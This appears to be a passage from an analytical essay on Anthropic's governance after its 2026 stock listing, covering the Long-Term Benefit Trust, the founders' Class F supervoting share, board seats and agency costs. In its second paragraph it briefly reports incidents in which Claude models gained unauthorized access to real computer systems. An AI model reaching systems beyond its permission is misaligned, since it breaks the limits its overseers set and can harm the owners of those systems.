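One decision from that period shows how hard it is to establish such harm. Anthropic used to pause work on a model that it might classify as dangerous. In February 2026, it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. Directors from the trust might have resisted the change, or they might have agreed that pausing would achieve little while rivals carried on. Hastings and Kreps were already on the board,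 but the public does not know what they thought of the change.

The trust has had less excuse for inaction since April 2026. That July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and later said it was planning an independent review with the evaluation group METR. The trustees have a right to ask what managers knew beforehand. Their agreement with the company covers resources as well as information, so they could also request their own technical staff. If they have not asked, they are partly responsible for their dependence on Anthropic's executives.

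## Anthropic's share structure for public listing and its founders' holding company

Anthropic's trustees now share control with Founder LLC, a holding company whose members are Anthropic's seven founders. Anthropic created it to prepare for listing its shares, which have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The trust still elects directors, but Founder LLC can outvote all the other stockholders on most other matters. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

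Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest in history. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, the founders sold another 23 million, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. With a $26 billion private placement, the sale raised more than $107 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at the offer price at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion including options and similar rights. The founders own about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

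### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and three of them carry votes but no claim on profits. The table draws on Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and on NDTV Profit.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
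| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Apparently the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares stop large partners from turning their investments into votes, whereas the OpenAI Foundation uses OpenAI's Class N shares to appoint directors. Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic with computing power, each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The restriction depends on who holds the share, because a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer.

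### How Founder LLC votes

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight changes so that it always has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole:

Class F votes = (50.1 ÷ 49.9) × all other votes

If the other shares have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sells another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 11.04 billion. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. If they held 10% of the Class A votes, their total would be 50.1% plus a tenth of 49.9%, or 55.1%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since Class N shares carry no votes.

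Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so Dario Amodei cannot direct the Class F share by himself. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can, though Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. Outside investors can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

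The founders needed something like this because their stakes are small. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder taking a company public as its chief executive. Ten-vote shares would have given the seven founders about 53% of the votes at first. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and, even with ten-vote shares, only 17% of the votes. Cloudflare's founders faced a milder version of this problem as they sold stock. The Class F share lets Anthropic's founders give away most of their wealth and keep 50.1% of the votes.

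### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share has no expiry date. According to Libnanews, a transition begins when Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, or about 18 months in total, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The founders cannot profit from the share itself, but a small group could control it for a long time, because two members are a majority when only three remain.

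The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which describes an early copy of the filing, refers to "co-founders or their successors". If successors count toward the minimum of three, the founders could postpone the end of the arrangement by admitting new people, so how long it lasts would depend heavily on how "successor" is defined.

A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If managers decide what counts as cause, the chief executive has some power over colleagues who are supposed to share control with him.

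Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL, the board will also become a *staggered board*, with directors split into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms. Many companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers. Even a buyer with enough votes to elect every director would need at least two annual elections to replace four members of a seven-member board.

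While the trust keeps its seats, however, a staggered board adds little protection, because a buyer could not elect a majority even if every seat open to stockholders came up at once. It would matter much more if the trust's Class T share were lost as well. Anthropic has also planned for that loss, so even if someone not bound by the mission obtained the share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public-benefit purpose.

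### The seventh director

Most accounts describe the board as having four directors from the trust and three from the other stockholders. According to a more detailed Associated Press report, carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects only three directors outright. It also nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to the report.

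This makes the trust's majority of four of the seven directors less secure than it appears. If the three stockholder-elected directors opposed the three whom the trust elects alone, the seventh would cast the deciding vote. The trustees might want to replace a seventh director who always sided with management, but they would have to ask a committee that includes management.

Nasdaq normally expects a listed company's nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group can elect most of the directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board, so the trust's power legally allows a founder to sit on a committee that can reject the trust's candidate.

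Anthropic has not used this freedom everywhere. Financial Express reports that its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, so the executives do not set their own pay. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.4 million.

In early October, the trust had not yet replaced Jay Kreps, one of its four appointees. The other three, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, may hold the seats that the trust can fill without anyone's consent. If Kreps held the seventh seat, the founders can influence who replaces him, and the trust has no majority until they agree to someone.

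### Who decides what

The table combines the reported terms with Delaware's default rules on charter amendments. A charter can require larger votes.

| Matter | Founder LLC | The trust | Other stockholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stockholder-elected directors | Can decide alone | No vote | At most 49.9% |
| Three directors elected by the trust | No vote | Decides alone | No vote |
| Seventh director | No vote, but founders have a voice on the nominating committee | Nominates, with the committee's consent | No vote |
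| Shareholder proposals | Can decide alone | No vote | At most 49.9% |
| Ordinary charter amendments, including dropping PBC status | Can approve or block what the board proposes | Acts through its directors | At most 49.9% |
| Amendments that harm Class A's special rights | Its approval is necessary but not enough | Acts through its directors | A majority of Class A must also approve |
| Amendments that harm Class T's powers | Its approval is necessary but not enough | Must normally consent | At most 49.9% |
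| Model releases, strategy and the chief executive's job | Acts through the directors it elects | Acts through the directors it elects | No direct say |

The other stockholders cannot pass a charter amendment that the founders oppose, even if they all vote for it. They also cannot block an ordinary amendment that the board proposes and the founders support. They can veto only changes to the special rights of their own class. For example, Class A holders who bought shares because of Anthropic's mission could not stop it from giving up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) unless the charter required a larger vote.

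Outside investors have also lost their say over the board. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it said it had added a seat for a director chosen by its newer investors. After the listing, the trust fills or nominates four directors and Founder LLC can choose the other three, leaving no seat for outside investors to fill.

The founders, through Founder LLC, can block a merger or an amendment by refusing to approve it, and the trust's directors can block one by refusing to propose it. But on a full board, the three directors whom the trust elects alone would need a fourth vote to block a proposal or to dismiss Dario Amodei.

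### Whether the founders could remove the trust

If investors wanted to abolish the trust because its directors kept delaying profitable models, they would need approval from a board whose members they cannot elect. They would then have to win a general vote in which they hold at most 49.9% of the votes. Delaware law would also give the trust a separate vote on any amendment that reduced the powers of its share. The trust is therefore very well protected from investors as long as the Class F share is voted in its favor.

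The founders would get further, because they could elect three directors who favored abolition. If the seventh director agreed, the board could propose the amendment. Founder LLC could then approve it without any other stockholder's support, but the trust's separate vote would normally stop them.

The main uncertainty is whether stockholders can still change the trust by a supermajority vote, a power called the failsafe. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes a threshold from a charter that predates the listing, and that threshold may no longer apply. Libnanews notes that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but does not give the vote required. The trust agreement could also still contain a failsafe.

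If a failsafe remains, it matters whether the Class F share counts toward its threshold. If the share counts and the threshold is 85% of all votes, the figure reported from an older document, outside investors could not reach it alone. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the other votes. If holders of a quarter of those other votes did not take part, the founders would need 93% of the rest. With a two-thirds threshold, they would need only about a third of the other votes.

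If only Class A votes counted, investors might still be able to end the trust. The founders' Class A shares would then matter most, because opponents with just over 15% of the votes can block a change that needs 85%.

The listing therefore weakens Fried and Reiter's main reason for preferring Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's (Fortune, June 2026). If the Class F share now counts toward the supermajority that can end the trust, investors can no longer end it on their own, and only a coalition led by the founders could do so.

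The founders could also weaken the trust without amending anything. They could withhold consent for the seventh director, or accept only candidates unlikely to disagree with them. They seem unlikely to undermine a trust they created, but the trust is supposed to work even if they change their minds.

### Anthropic's case for founder control

Anthropic's filing describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI in 2020 and have worked together since. Four people must normally agree on decisions at Anthropic, whereas Musk alone has control at SpaceX. This offers some protection against one person's bad judgment, although people who have worked together for so long may make the same mistakes.

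Protection from takeovers is a stronger argument. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Musk's offer because it far exceeded their advisers' valuation of the company. A PBC's directors have more freedom to refuse, but shareholders who want the money can replace them. At Anthropic, a buyer who acquired every Class A share still could not elect one director without the founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this effect in its prospectus, and also that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from other stockholders'.

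The trust alone could have provided much of this protection. If it had held four secure seats, a buyer could not have taken over the board, whoever elected the other three directors. The Class F share mainly adds control over those three seats, mergers and amendments, and perhaps the failsafe.

Anthropic also wants to be able to give up revenue without facing an investor revolt. The Straits Times quotes two examples from the filing. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and it chose not to build image or video generators. These decisions are weak evidence that the founders needed a majority of the votes, because Anthropic made them before Founder LLC had any. Anthropic also made the second decision partly to save computing for research.

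The 80% pledge is more persuasive. At the offer price, it covers close to $120 billion of stock. If three more months of safety testing reduced a $1.5 trillion company's value by 1%, or $15 billion, the founders would lose about $1.5 billion with their current shares, but only $300 million after giving away 80% of them. They would then have much less to gain personally from releasing the model early.

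But the founders keep most of the incentive until they make the gifts. If the charities kept the stock, they would bear much of the later loss, and founders who cared about those charities might see that as a reason to hurry, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors might. Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5% of its stock, or about $75 billion at the same valuation, to a public-benefit fund. This pledge raises the same problem.

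### Objections to the founders' control

Founder LLC can reelect Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board that supervises them. Fama and Jensen argued that the people who propose decisions should not also approve them, but the Amodeis propose decisions as executives, sit on the board that approves them, and belong to the group that elects three of the board's seven members. The other five founders could outvote them in Founder LLC, but would have to vote against a chief executive they have worked with for years.

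Outside stockholders sometimes push for more caution. According to The Straits Times, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares had protected the company from its critics as well as from short-term investors. At Anthropic, stockholders worried about a model's safety could submit a proposal, but they could not pass it without the founders' support.

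Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, questions whether the people in charge can judge their own success. She told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The founders will decide how much revenue to give up for the mission, and they work among people who mostly believe that their products are good for the world.

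Gadinis also doubts that the trust can easily correct them, since it may be unable to remove a majority of the directors. He is more hopeful about the listing, because investors and journalists will ask Anthropic many more questions now that its shares trade publicly. The listing also lets shareholders with as little as $2 million of stock sue over the duty to balance profit with the mission.

### Whose agency costs the structure reduces

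Founder LLC probably increases agency costs for investors. The founders have at least 50.1% of the votes with about 10% of the equity, a ratio of about five to one, compared with less than three to one at Novo Nordisk and about two to one at SpaceX. If they wasted $15 billion on a badly chosen project, other owners would lose about $13.5 billion and could not replace a director in response. Once the founders had given away 80% of their stock, the other owners would bear $14.7 billion of the loss.

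Evidence from other companies supports the same conclusion, but it does not fit Anthropic very well. *Misalignment Under the Radar* cites research in which companies with both dual-class shares and staggered boards returned less than benchmark stock indices. Anthropic will not have a staggered board until the founders' special share is gone, and the comparison cannot show that the voting rules caused the poor returns.

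Buyers knew about the Class F share and still paid more for Anthropic's shares than the original range of $70 to $78. This strong demand does not settle the question, because they might have paid even more for shares with equal votes. Any such discount would have cost Anthropic's existing owners, including the founders, because the company would have raised less money per share.

Founder LLC reduces the risk to the mission's beneficiaries that impatient investors will take control or vote to abolish the trust. Its members can support a safety delay that every other stockholder opposes. But it does nothing to supervise the founders, who can also support an early release. If they misjudge a model or put too much weight on growth, only the trust's directors are there to stop them, and the founders may have a say over the director who gives the trust its majority.

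The founders could have had the same protection from investors while holding less power over their supervisors. Founder LLC could have held a veto over takeovers and changes to the trust, and the trustees could have chosen four directors without anyone's consent. The founders would have lost some influence, but the trust would have been more likely to reduce the company's agency costs.

Founder LLC also cannot free Anthropic from its commitments to suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, an average of about $17.5 billion a quarter, which is slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the offering, so it could afford to hold back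 a model for three months. Repeated delays would be harder to afford, whoever controlled the votes, because the payments would still be due.
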